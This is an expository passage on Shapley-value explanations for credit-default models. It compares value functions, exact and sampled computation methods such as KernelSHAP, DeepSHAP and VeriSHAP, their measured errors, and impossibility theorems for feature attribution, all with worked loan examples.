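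The lender can solve this problem and keep the additive scale by explaining the difference between two scores, which is the log-odds of one outcome against the other. In the table, short employment raises the log-odds of default against repaying on time by 1 and leaves the log-odds of default against paying late unchanged. With only two outcomes, this difference is the ordinary log-odds, so the problem does not arise for a network that predicts only default or no default. If the lender explains probabilities instead, each feature's bars across the three outcomes (here −24.3, +17.8 and +6.5) must sum to zero, because the probabilities always sum to 100%.

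### Three ways to fill in the unknown features

So far an unknown feature has counted as absent. This is an example of a single-reference value function. If f is the model's output, x the applicant, r the reference case and U the set of features outside the coalition S, it is

v(S) = f(x_S, r_U)

meaning that the known features take the applicant's values and the rest take the reference's. Nair and colleagues use this version for refused credit applications. In their example, built on simulated data, the reference has a 1.6% probability of default and a refused applicant 29.4%, a gap of 3.24 in log-odds. The age of the applicant's oldest credit account contributes 1.93 of this, and the number of credit inquiries in the past year 1.01.

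The choice of reference can change the bars even when it does not change the starting value. Under the lender's network, an applicant whose only risk feature is a missed payment has the same 4.7% probability of default as one with no risk features. If the lender uses the applicant with the missed payment as the reference, the missed payment contributes 0, because the applicant being explained also has one, and the other two features contribute 34.2 points each.

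The marginal value function avoids relying on one reference. It takes the unknown features from each of n background cases in turn, for example past applicants, and averages the predictions:

v(S) = (1/n) × Σ f(x_S, b_U), summed over the background cases b

This gives the same result as computing a separate single-reference chart for every background case and averaging the charts, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves. The lender can choose which cases to include in the background. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), for instance, averages over applicants who passed, because its purpose is to explain refusals.

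The conditional value function is the model's expected output given what is known about the applicant:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The conditional average includes only people who share the applicant's known features. When features are independent, it equals the marginal average over the same population.

Take a background of 80 past applicants, of whom 16 have a missed payment and 24 have short employment. These are the same 20% and 30% as in the scorecard example, but now the two features tend to occur together, and 12 people have both. In every group, a quarter have a high repayment burden. If only the new applicant's missed payment is known, the network's output could be any of three numbers:

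- With the applicant who has no risk features as the reference, it is 4.7%.
- The marginal average is 18.7%, because 30% of all past applicants have short employment.
- The conditional average is 31.4%, because 75% of those with a missed payment have short employment.

Repeating this for every coalition gives a complete set of exact Shapley values for each choice.

| Value function | Starting probability | Missed payment | Short employment | High repayment burden |
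|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference: no risk features | 4.7% | 19.1 | 19.1 | 30.2 |
| Single reference: missed payment only | 4.7% | 0 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Marginal average | 14.5% | 18.6 | 14.9 | 25.0 |
| Conditional average | 14.5% | 20.3 | 11.0 | 27.3 |

Each row adds up to 73.1%, apart from rounding. The network treats missed payments and short employment identically, but under the marginal average the missed payment has the longer bar because it is rarer. The conditional average widens the difference because a missed payment is also good evidence of short employment, while only half of people with short employment have missed a payment.

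The choice of average also affects the scorecard's contributions. For these 80 people, the marginal average gives the same log-odds contributions as before, 0.8, 0.7 and 1.5, but the conditional average gives 0.875, 0.625 and 1.5. So the contributions that software copies from a scorecard are not always exact Shapley values under a conditional average.

### Which answer the word "exact" refers to

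*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this variety makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a justification, because the theorem gives one answer for each value function but no way to choose between them. The paper adds that the axioms apply to v rather than to the model, so the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. It proposes the single-reference version and proves a uniqueness theorem for it in terms of the model itself, though the user still has to choose the reference.

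Researchers disagree about whether to use the marginal or the conditional version. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Chen and colleagues note that the marginal version can be interpreted directly as the effect of changing the values that go into the computer, without changing anything about the person. A loan officer needs the marginal version or a single reference to find out how the program responds to its input fields, but needs the conditional version to find out how far learning of a missed payment should change their expectation of the program's output.

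A chart labelled SHAP may show any of three versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, then replaced it with the marginal average by assuming that features are independent, and simplified further to a single reference made of average feature values by assuming that the model is linear. For the lender's network, that single reference is an imaginary applicant with 0.2 of a missed payment, 0.3 of short employment and 0.25 of a high repayment burden, whose probability of default is 7.6%, about half the true average of 14.5%.

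Usage is still divided between the conditional and marginal versions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Sarpong and Commey report that KernelSHAP, a widely used program, takes the marginal average by default. Sarpong and Commey call the marginal average "interventional", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* uses that word for filling in the unknown features according to a causal model. A lender can avoid the confusion by giving the formula and naming the background data.

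The lender also has to decide what counts as one feature. If it combines the missed payment and short employment into one feature and uses the applicant with no risk features as the reference, the network's bars for the combined feature and the repayment burden are 34.2 points each. The burden's bar rises from 30.2 because the 24 points that appear only when all three risk features are present are now split between two features instead of three.

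Nair and colleagues combine features in this way when several measure nearly the same thing. For an applicant with an 85.8% probability of default, their three measures of overdue debt contributed 1.85, 0.98 and 1.71 in log-odds, a total of about 4.55. When overdue debt was treated as one of five combined features, it contributed 4.48, and the contribution of credit age rose from 1.57 to 1.79, even though the network and the applicant's credit age were the same.

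## Why Shapley values are usually estimated, and how large the error is

The network in the previous section has three features, so eight runs give every coalition value. With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and if the unknown features take their values from background data, the model has to run once per background case for each coalition. With 100 background cases, six features need at most 6,400 runs, which a laptop can do in seconds. A neural network's Shapley values can therefore be computed exactly when it has few features, and a lender with a six-feature network has no reason to estimate them.

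In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) timed a standard program that works through every coalition on a graphics processor. The program took 9 seconds to explain one prediction of a credit network with 20 features, and it ran out of memory on a network with 22. The Equifax network that McBurnett and colleagues studied has 30 inputs and therefore about 1.1 billion coalitions. With 100 background cases, working through them all would take about 107 billion runs of the network.

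### Why a probability is harder to explain than log-odds

For some models, a formula can replace the enumeration. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing its average output. One half of the proof uses the fact that the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their total from the prediction gives the average.

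For the other half, they compute the average n + 1 times, each time raising the probability that each feature takes the applicant's value by a different amount. These averages determine the sum of the coalition values at each coalition size. These sums are enough for the Shapley formula, because it gives all coalitions of the same size the same weight. Repeating the calculation with one feature switched on and then off gives that feature's Shapley value. The difficulty therefore depends on whether there is a quick way to average the model, not on the number of coalitions in itself.

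The scorecard's average log-odds is quick to compute, with one multiplication per feature. The average probability, 16.2%, required a sum over all eight types of applicant, because it differs from the probability at the average log-odds. Van den Broeck and colleagues report that computing the Shapley values of a logistic regression's probability is #P-hard. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a puzzle has. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

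The case of very large weights helps explain why even so simple a model can be intractable. Nearly every predicted probability is then close to 0 or 1, so the average probability is almost the same as the share of feature combinations whose total points exceed a threshold. Finding that share means counting the subsets of a list of numbers that sum to more than a threshold, which is a well-known #P-hard problem.

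However, computing exact Shapley values is hard only in the worst case, and a lender's scorecard is rarely the worst case. Suppose a scorecard has 30 features, and an applicant has lost a whole number of points between 0 and 50 on each. If the baseline is the best possible profile, a coalition's value depends only on the total points lost on its features, and at most 1,501 totals are possible. Software can count the coalitions of each size that have each total, which takes fewer than 50,000 counts per feature, instead of evaluating a billion coalitions. The hard cases must therefore have weights with many digits.

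The hardness result also covers neural networks with sigmoid units, which in general have no such shortcut. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), by Arenas and colleagues, adds non-approximability results, which rule out even a fast approximation with guaranteed accuracy for some models. Such results usually concern relative error, which is measured as a fraction of the true value. They don't rule out sampling methods that guarantee a margin in percentage points, although that margin may be much larger than the value a short bar represents.

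Conditional Shapley values are even harder to compute when features depend on each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that they are intractable even for linear regression under naive Bayes, one of the simplest models of dependent features. A scorecard's exact log-odds contributions avoid this problem because they compare the applicant with a reference and do not predict one feature from another.

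### Exact methods for trees and for products

Decision trees are the main exception among complex models. A tree sends each applicant down one path of yes-or-no questions to a final prediction. Whether an applicant reaches a given end point depends only on the features along the path to it, so software can calculate each end point's contribution separately and add up the results. Van den Broeck and colleagues list decision trees among the models whose Shapley values can be computed efficiently when features are independent. They also proved that computing the conditional version from the training data is #P-hard. TreeSHAP, the popular program for trees, therefore cannot give the exact conditional values it was first said to give.

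TreeSHAP often uses its own value function, which handles a question about an unknown feature by averaging the branches in proportion to how many training cases took each. Its answers are exact for that value function, apart from rounding. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding can make these answers badly wrong. The researchers trained forests of trees on five collections of texts. On the four collections where trees could be up to 100 questions deep, the sum of the bars from the standard program missed the required total by about a billion. The problem did not arise on the fifth, where they capped the depth at 20. An officer would notice an error that large, and checking the total would catch it.

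Mohammadi and colleagues' own method works for models whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a sum of such products. Logistic regression has this form if the lender explains the odds rather than the probability. In the scorecard from earlier, a missed payment and short employment each multiply the odds of default by e, and a high repayment burden multiplies them by e². Their formula for a feature that multiplies the output by u is

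φᵢ = v(∅) × (uᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − t + t uⱼ) dt

where v(∅) is the reference output and the product runs over the other features. The integral replaces the sum over coalitions. Its contents are a polynomial in t, so evaluating it at n/2 well-chosen points, rounded up, gives the exact answer. For the scorecard, two points give bars of 0.75, 0.75 and 1.18, which add up to the rise in the odds from 0.05 to 2.72.

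A lender that explains odds can therefore compute exact Shapley values for a model with hundreds of features, though few loan officers think in odds. The method needs far fewer points if the user accepts a tiny error. With a tolerance of one millionth, explaining a survival model with 396,065 features took 0.36 seconds, compared with 311 seconds for the exact version. A typical neural network doesn't have this product structure, so explaining it requires a more general method.

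### Sampling the order of the features

The simplest general method follows the definition of the Shapley value but uses only some of the orders:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Run the model on the reference case.
3. Change the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in that order, and run the model after each change.
4. Record how much the output moved at each step as that feature's contribution.
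5. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's contributions.

The six possible orders give these contributions, in percentage points, for the lender's network. The reference is the applicant with no risk features. A is the missed payment, B is short employment and C is the high repayment burden.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 22.2 | 46.2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 46.2 | 22.2 |
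| B, A, C | 22.2 | 0 | 46.2 |
| B, C, A | 46.2 | 0 | 22.2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 46.2 | 22.2 |
| C, B, A | 46.2 | 0 | 22.2 |
| Average | 19.1 | 19.1 | 30.2 |

No single order gives the missed payment a contribution near its true value of 19.1 points. The standard deviation of its contribution across orders is 20.7 points, slightly more than the value itself. If the software averages m random orders, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × 20.7/√m, so a margin of 2 points takes about 410 orders, and a margin of 1 point takes four times as many. With only two orders, both give the missed payment a contribution of 0 one time in four. The chart would then show that the missed payment had no effect, even though correcting it would cut this applicant's probability of default by 46.2 points.

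Sampling 410 orders is unnecessary when there are only six, but the same formula applies to larger networks, where the software has to estimate the standard deviation from the orders it has drawn. With 30 features, 410 orders take about 12,700 runs for a single reference, compared with 1.1 billion for every coalition. The number of orders needed for a given margin depends on how much a feature's contribution varies and does not necessarily increase with the number of features.

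One feature order is enough to calculate Shapley values for the scorecard's log-odds, because a missed payment adds 1 wherever it comes in the order. Boetius and colleagues prove more generally that a feature in a linear model adds its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average, whichever coalition it joins. Sampling error therefore comes entirely from joint effects between features.

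Following each random order with its reverse removes much of the sampling error. If two features have a joint effect, whichever comes second gets the credit, so averaging an order with its reverse splits the credit equally, as the Shapley formula does. The network's log-odds have only one joint effect, between the missed payment and short employment, so a single pair of orders gives the exact values. The order A, B, C gives 0, 2 and 2 for A, B and C, its reverse gives 2, 0 and 2, and the average is 1, 1 and 2.

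When the rise is measured in probability, some error remains because part of it appears only when all three features are present. But each pair of orders now gives the missed payment either 11.1 or 23.1 points, so about 31 pairs, or 62 orders instead of 410, are enough for a margin of error of 2 points.

### KernelSHAP's weighted regression

KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, doesn't use orders. It treats the search for Shapley values as a regression, in which the data points are coalitions and the unknowns are the bars. The bars are the numbers φ₁, …, φₙ that minimise

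Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over every coalition S except the empty and the complete one, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The bars also have to satisfy the constraint that they add up to the prediction minus the starting value. The weight, or kernel, is

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. In words, the regression looks for the additive model that best imitates the coalition values. van Batenburg gives a full proof that with these weights the unique solution is the Shapley values. Game theorists already knew a result of this kind, and Lundberg and Lee carried it over to machine learning.

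The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.0014 for a coalition of five. Coalitions of one feature show the effect of each feature alone, and coalitions of all but one show the effect of removing that feature from the full set.

With three features, all six weights are 1/3, so a person can do the regression by hand. Relative to the reference, the missed payment alone adds 0 points, which suggests a bar of 0. The other two features together add 22.2 points. Since the three bars must total 68.4, that leaves 46.2 for the missed payment. The best compromise between 0 and 46.2 is their average, 23.1. Short employment also gets 23.1, and the repayment burden gets the average of 22.2 and 46.2, which is 34.2. These three averages total 80.4 points, 12.0 too many. The best fit that totals 68.4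 lowers each by 4.0, which gives the exact Shapley values of 19.1, 19.1 and 30.2.

When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples coalitions, drawing those with higher weights more often, and fits the regression to the sample. Paired sampling also includes each drawn coalition's complement, which contains all the other features. This serves the same purpose as reversing an order of features.

Errors remain when the sample is incomplete. Suppose the software has drawn two pairs for the lender's network, which cover four of the six coalitions in the regression. If the pairs are the missed payment alone with its complement and short employment alone with its complement, the regression gives bars of 23.1 for the missed payment, 23.1 for short employment and 22.2 for the repayment burden. They add up to 68.4, but the repayment burden has dropped from first place to last. If the second pair is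 the repayment burden alone with its complement instead, the bars are 23.1, 11.1 and 34.2. The missed payment then appears to matter about twice as much as short employment, although the network treats them identically.

### Other ways to estimate the bars

LeverageSHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, fits the same regression as KernelSHAP but samples coalitions using leverage scores, which measure how strongly each data point can affect a regression. This makes every coalition size equally likely. KernelSHAP draws sizes near the middle less often; with 23 features, it draws coalitions of size 1 six times as often as coalitions of size 11.

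Regression-adjusted sampling first fits a simple model, such as a linear function or a set of trees, to sampled coalition values. The simple model's Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. The software then uses sampling to estimate Shapley values only for the differences between the real coalition values and the fitted ones, and adds these estimates to the simple model's Shapley values. Linearity, one of Shapley's axioms, justifies the addition. The sampling error is small when the simple model fits well, because the differences are small, but a poor fit brings little gain.

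DeepSHAP uses the network's inner workings instead of sampling coalitions. It replaces each non-linear step with a straight line between the reference and the applicant, then passes contributions back through the layers. In the lender's network, the hidden unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1. DeepSHAP therefore splits the unit's output equally between the missed payment and short employment. The three contributions are 1, 1 and 2 in log-odds. Together they raise the probability by 68.4 points, or 17.1 points per unit of log-odds, so the final bars are 17.1, 17.1 and 34.2.

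The exact values are 19.1, 19.1 and 30.2 for the neural network and 16.4, 16.4 and 35.5 for the scorecard. DeepSHAP gives the same chart for both, so it hides the difference between them. Running the program again or giving it more computing time would produce the same wrong bars, because the error isn't random.

FastSHAP trains a second neural network to produce the bars. The network learns from many cases to make KernelSHAP's regression error small on average, and one run then gives the bars for a new applicant. The method suits an adviser that has to explain thousands of predictions a minute. But the bars are themselves predictions, so they can be good on average and still be wrong for an unusual applicant. To check, the lender has to compute that applicant's exact values or a very accurate estimate of them.

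### Why wrong bars still add up

All the wrong charts above add up to 68.4 points. Each order that the software samples starts at the reference and ends at the applicant, so its steps must add up to the whole gap, and the average over any number of orders has the same total. KernelSHAP constrains its regression to match the total. DeepSHAP's straight lines all end at the applicant's actual output, so its bars add up too. FastSHAP's users can enforce the total by dividing any shortfall equally among the bars.

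A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual bars are accurate. Checking the total does catch faults such as the rounding errors in deep trees. If a program samples different orders for each feature, the bars may not add up exactly, and the gap gives a rough idea of the error. But the chart won't show this gap if the program first spreads it across the bars.

A better check for a sampling method is to run it several times with different random choices and compare the bars. Boetius and colleagues note that a single run of KernelSHAP or a similar estimator doesn't show how much the answer would vary between runs. Repetition doesn't reveal an error that is the same every time, such as DeepSHAP's. To detect that kind of error, the lender needs exact values for at least some applicants.

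### Exact values for medium-sized networks

Researchers have mostly tested estimators on very small networks or on trees, because those were the models with exact values to compare against. Boetius and colleagues point out that results from such models may not carry over to realistic neural networks. Their program, VeriSHAP, computes exact values for a wider range of models by finding upper and lower limits on each Shapley value and narrowing them until they meet.

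The program sorts the coalitions into groups and finds the least and the most that a feature could add to any coalition in each group. In the lender's network, a missed payment adds between 0 and 46.2 points, so with a single group its bar must lie between those values. Suppose the program then separates the coalitions that include short employment from those that don't. A missed payment always adds 0 without short employment and between 22.2 and 46.2 points with it. Each group has half of the Shapley weight, so the bar must lie between 11.1 and 23.1 points. Splitting the second group by the repayment burden gives exactly 19.1.

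On a real network, the program finds the limits by passing ranges of values through the layers, a technique other researchers developed to prove that networks behave safely. These limits can be wider than the true ones. The program saves time when all the coalitions in a group give the same answer, because it never has to split that group.

Boetius and colleagues trained networks on public data sets and explained ten predictions from each, with 100 background cases and a limit of 600 seconds per prediction. The table gives median times for some of these networks. The fourth column shows the time until every Shapley value was known to within 10% of the network's output.

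| Data set | Features | Running every coalition | VeriSHAP: within 10% | VeriSHAP: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Credit default | 23 | out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

VeriSHAP computed exact Shapley values for tabular data sets with up to 25 features (2²⁵ coalitions), and useful limits on the values for data sets with up to 60. It failed to find tight limits for three data sets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, so the number of features is a poor guide to whether the method will work. In one image example with 64 regions (2⁶⁴ coalitions), it computed exact values in 34 seconds because hiding many combinations of regions did not change the output.

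The 10% standard also allows large errors in individual bars, because it is 10% of the network's output rather than of the bar. For a predicted probability of 73.1%, it would allow an error of 7.3 points either way. A bar with a true value of 19.1 points could then be estimated at anywhere from about 12 to 26, and a bar of 5 points might have the wrong sign.

Still, the credit-default result is encouraging for lenders. Computing exact values for a network with three layers of 64 units took a little over two minutes per applicant, which is acceptable for auditing a sample of decisions but too slow for a chart that a loan officer is waiting to see. Boetius and colleagues used such exact values to compare estimators and found that LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP. The regression-adjusted method that fits a linear function performed about as well as LeverageSHAP, while the version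 that fits trees did well on some data sets and badly on others.

Estimating Shapley values to high accuracy can take longer than calculating them exactly. Boetius and colleagues increased KernelSHAP's sample until it filled the graphics processor's memory, and repeated each run 100 times to see how much the answers varied. KernelSHAP still did not match VeriSHAP's accuracy on the three data sets they tested. With the largest sample, the 100 repetitions took 351 seconds for the cars network and 123 seconds for the credit-default network, while VeriSHAP calculated the exact values in 316 and 133 seconds. A single KernelSHAP run is much faster, so it remains the practical choice when a rough answer is enough.

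### Measured errors of 10% to 43%

Mohammadi and colleagues report error as the largest error on any bar divided by the longest true bar for the same case. They tested KernelSHAP and a program that samples orders on 80 texts from four collections, with 1,000 samples per explanation and 30 background texts. Depending on the collection, the median error was between 10% and 43% of the longest bar for KernelSHAP and between about 16% and 84% for the order-sampling program. KernelSHAP was more accurate on 61 of the 80 texts.

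If the longest bar in a loan officer's chart is 30 points, an error of 10% is 3 points and an error of 43% is about 13 points. A 3-point error would rarely change a decision, but a 13-point error could make a minor feature look like one of the main reasons for refusing the loan.

These errors may not be typical of a credit network. The models were support vector machines, which classify a text by its similarity to training texts, and they had 5,000 features, one for each word or pair of words. The estimates used 1,000 samples, which is very few for that many features. With the same number of samples, a credit network with 23 features could have much smaller errors, or larger ones if its features interact strongly. Mohammadi and colleagues could measure the errors because they chose models whose structure let their own method compute the exact values, so the results may not apply to other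 kinds of model. They do show that a popular program can produce a chart with large errors when it uses a modest number of samples.

### Error from the background data

Even a calculation that covers every coalition can depend on chance if the background cases are sampled. The lender may want the marginal average over all past applicants but use only a small sample to save time. Boetius and colleagues used 100 background cases in their main comparison. Mohammadi and colleagues used 30, and they treat the difference between a sample and the full population as a separate source of error that their accuracy guarantee does not cover.

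The 80 past applicants from the previous section show how large the error can be. Each marginal bar is the average of that bar across many charts, one per background case. For the applicant with all three risk features, the missed payment's bar is 0 when the background case also has a missed payment. Otherwise it is 19.1, 23.1, 34.2 or 46.2 points, depending on the background case's other two features. The average is 18.6 points and the standard deviation is 11.3.

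If the lender draws background cases at random from a large population with the same proportions, the 95% margin on the missed payment's bar is about 7.0 points with 10 cases, 4.1 with 30, 2.2 with 100 and 0.7 with 1,000. Running every coalition doesn't reduce these margins, and neither does repeating the calculation with the same background cases, which would give identical bars and a false impression of precision. The lender has to draw a new background each time to see this error.

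A program that samples orders can avoid the small background by drawing a new past applicant as the reference for every order. In the example, this raises the standard deviation of one draw only from 20.7 points with a fixed reference to 21.0, so a margin of 2 points takes about 420 orders instead of 410. Each order still needs only four runs of the network. KernelSHAP usually runs the network on the whole background for each coalition, so the number of runs rises in proportion to the number of background cases.

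The conditional average has a more serious problem, because it may rest on very few cases. Only 16 of the 80 past applicants had a missed payment, and 12 of those had short employment. If the 80 are a random sample, the uncertainty in that 75% share alone gives the conditional average of 31.4% a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Only four applicants had both a missed payment and a high repayment burden, and with 20 features, many coalitions would match no past applicants.

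Software therefore has to estimate the conditional averages with a statistical model. Olsen and Christensen describe two approaches. One draws plausible values for the unknown features, given the known ones, and averages the predictions of the model being explained. The other trains a regression to predict that model's output from the known features, either separately for each coalition or once for all of them. To isolate the error that this estimation causes, they simulated data with eight features and evaluated every coalition.

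Olsen and Christensen found that methods assuming a normal distribution did best when the simulated data followed one, but became much less accurate when the data followed a different distribution. They recommend TabPFN, which gave the smallest error or came close to it in most of their tests. TabPFN is a network trained on more than 100 million artificial tables, and it can make predictions for a new table without further training. A lender rarely knows the true distribution of its applicants, so it cannot measure this error directly the way researchers can with simulated data.

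### When the ranking changes

Many users look first at the longest bar, and a refusal notice may list only the top few reasons. Small errors matter most when two bars are close. In the lender's network, the repayment burden leads the other two features by 11 points, but an estimate from a single random order ranks it first only one time in three, because the feature that comes last in the order always gets the longest bar. If the software averages ten random orders, another feature still gets a longer bar than the repayment burden in about 21% of charts. With 100 orders, this almost never happens.

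The background sample can also change the ranking. Under the marginal average, the exact bars for the missed payment and short employment are 18.6 and 14.9 points. The gap comes only from background cases that have one of the two features but not the other. Among past applicants, 15% had short employment without a missed payment and 5% had the reverse. A sample of 30 would contain, on average, 4.5 and 1.5 such people. Chance can reverse such small numbers, and about 9% of 30-case samples would rank short employment above the missed payment. If the notice had room for two reasons and the repayment burden came first, the applicant's second reason would depend on which 30 people the lender drew.

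## What exact Shapley values still leave out

The lender can remove all estimation error by running every coalition against a fixed reference. The bars then equal the Shapley values exactly, but they can still mislead the loan officer.

For the applicant with all three risk features, the scorecard and the small network have the same log-odds bars of 1, 1 and 2. If the missed payment turns out to be the bank's mistake, the scorecard's prediction falls from 73.1% to 50.0%, while the network's falls to 26.9%, low enough for the lender to accept the applicant. The officer could not have predicted this difference from the bars.

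A chart in percentage points does distinguish the two models, since the missed payment's bar is 16.4 points under the scorecard and 19.1 under the network. It still doesn't show how much the correction would change the prediction. An officer who subtracts the bar from the network's 73.1% gets 54.0%, but removing the missed payment lowers the prediction by 46.2 points, to 26.9%.

The gap arises because the bar averages over coalitions, and the officer's correction corresponds to only one of them, in which the other two features are already known. That coalition has a weight of 1/3 in the network's bar. With n features its weight is 1/n, so in a 30-feature model it makes up only a thirtieth of the average. The bar matches the effect of the correction if the feature adds the same amount to every coalition, as in the scorecard's log-odds. Otherwise, they match only by coincidence.

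A chart also contains fewer numbers than the model it describes. A model with three yes-or-no features makes eight predictions, but its chart has only a starting value and three bars, so infinitely many models can produce the same chart. A lender could narrow down the possible models by reporting the features' joint effects separately.

### The impossibility theorem

When a feature takes many values, its bar may not even show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose a model uses only one feature, the share of the credit limit that an applicant has borrowed. The applicant has borrowed 50%. The background consists of past applicants, half of whom had borrowed 20% and half 80%. The table gives the predicted probability of default under two possible models.

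| Share of limit borrowed | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 35% | 25% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

Under both models, the exact Shapley value is the applicant's prediction minus the background average, 30 − 20 = 10 points. If the applicant pays the balance down to 45%, the predicted risk falls 5 points under the rising model and rises 5 points under the falling one. The calculation never runs either model at 45% or 55%, so the bar does not depend on either model's predictions there.

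Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any attribution method that meets two conditions:

- Completeness: the bars have sum fidelity, as defined earlier.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's bar is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

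Marginal Shapley values meet both conditions. So does integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the applicant. Conditional Shapley values break this version of linearity when features depend on each other, as the scorecard's contributions of 0.875 and 0.625 showed earlier. But they have the same problem. With only one feature, there are no others to condition on, so the marginal and conditional values in the table are both 10 points.

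The theorem also assumes that some background cases lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the model could be any member of a class flexible enough to follow a chosen pattern inside that range and a different one outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Under these assumptions, for any pattern near the applicant and any number on the bar, some model in the class follows that pattern and produces that number.

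Suppose an officer who sees a bar of +10 answers "falling" with probability q. Both models in the table produce this bar, so the officer is right with probability q if the model is falling and 1 − q if it is rising. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the officer ignored the chart and flipped a weighted coin. The theorem is about a test's sensitivity and specificity, which are its rates of correct answers under the two possibilities. For any test that uses only the attribution, the two guaranteed rates can't add up to more than 1.

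Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of a faulty inference from Shapley values. Researchers studying clinical trials took values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. A rule with a value of zero can still have a large effect, so to check, they would have had to drop the rule and recalculate the measure.

### What the theorem leaves untouched

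The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it doesn't show that a user will do badly with the particular network a lender has trained. Training might rarely produce models whose explanations mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a simple family of models, ax² − x and its higher powers, where a is random. They put the share of these models whose bar has the wrong sign at between a quarter and a half.

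For example, suppose the applicant's value is 1 and the background values are split equally between −0.8 and 0.8. With a = 1, the applicant's output is 0 and the background average is 0.64, so the bar is −0.64, even though raising the feature slightly from 1 would raise the output. If a follows a standard normal distribution, the bar and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of models.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight public data sets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing for judging which direction of change would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method did badly on images.

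These experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. They used KernelSHAP with 500 sampled coalitions and 100 background cases, so estimation error may account for some of the failures. The test of direction also treated a larger positive bar as stronger evidence that raising the feature would raise the output, which is an inference that fails even for a linear model. If more debt always raises the predicted risk, an applicant with less debt than average still gets a negative bar. A careful reader would consider whether the applicant is above or below average, but the test did not. This may help explain why integrated gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, which no applicant can be below, than when it was the average.

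The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attributions. A user who knows that the model is linear can find a feature's weight by dividing its bar by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Users can also still use the bars to divide the gap between a prediction and its starting value among the features. The theorem doesn't directly cover features with only two values, such as the missed payment, but that feature's 19.1-point bar and 46.2-point effect are enough to show that a forecast based on the bar can fail there too.

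Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 5% of its range ever moves the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. By their formula, five runs at random points would detect such a change at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. A loan officer who wants to test one specific correction needs only one run.

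### Correlated features and impossible applicants

A model's response to changed inputs is harder to interpret when some combinations of inputs cannot occur. Suppose a lender records whether an applicant has missed a payment in the last three months and whether they have missed one in the last year. Anyone who missed one in the last three months also missed one in the last year. Among past applicants, 80% missed no payments in the last year, 10% missed one in the last year but not in the last three months, and 10% missed one in the last three months.

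A network predicts a 10% risk of default for applicants with neither entry, 20% for those with only the past-year entry and 50% for those with both. It also returns a prediction for a recent missed payment without one in the past year, an impossible combination that never appears in a real application. The table shows exact bars, in percentage points, for an applicant with both entries. The first two rows differ only in the prediction for the impossible case. The third row is for another network that ignores the past-year field and predicts 50% with a recent missed payment and 10% otherwise.

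| Network | Marginal: recent | Marginal: past year | Conditional: recent | Conditional: past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both fields, 40% for the impossible case | 27 | 8 | 25 | 10 |
| Uses both fields, 5% for the impossible case | 13 | 22 | 25 | 10 |
| Ignores the past-year field | 36 | 0 | 28 | 8 |

The marginal average combines the applicant's recent missed payment with the past-year entries of other people, most of whom have no missed payments. This means running the network on an impossible case, a recent missed payment with none in the past year, and the ranking of the two bars depends on the network's output for that case. Two networks that agree on every real applicant can therefore get opposite rankings.

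The conditional average avoids the impossible case because it includes only people who share the applicant's known features. But in the last row it gives 8 points to the past-year field, which that network never uses. A past-year missed payment is evidence of a recent one, so learning of it raises the expected prediction from 14% to 30%, and the Shapley formula gives the field credit for that information. If a loan officer corrected the field, the prediction would not change.

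Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal average. They treat the program's inputs as values a person can set directly, however the real-world quantities behind them are related. Bilodeau and colleagues credit them and other researchers with showing that conditional values can be large for completely irrelevant features. By this standard, the 8 points in the last row are an error.

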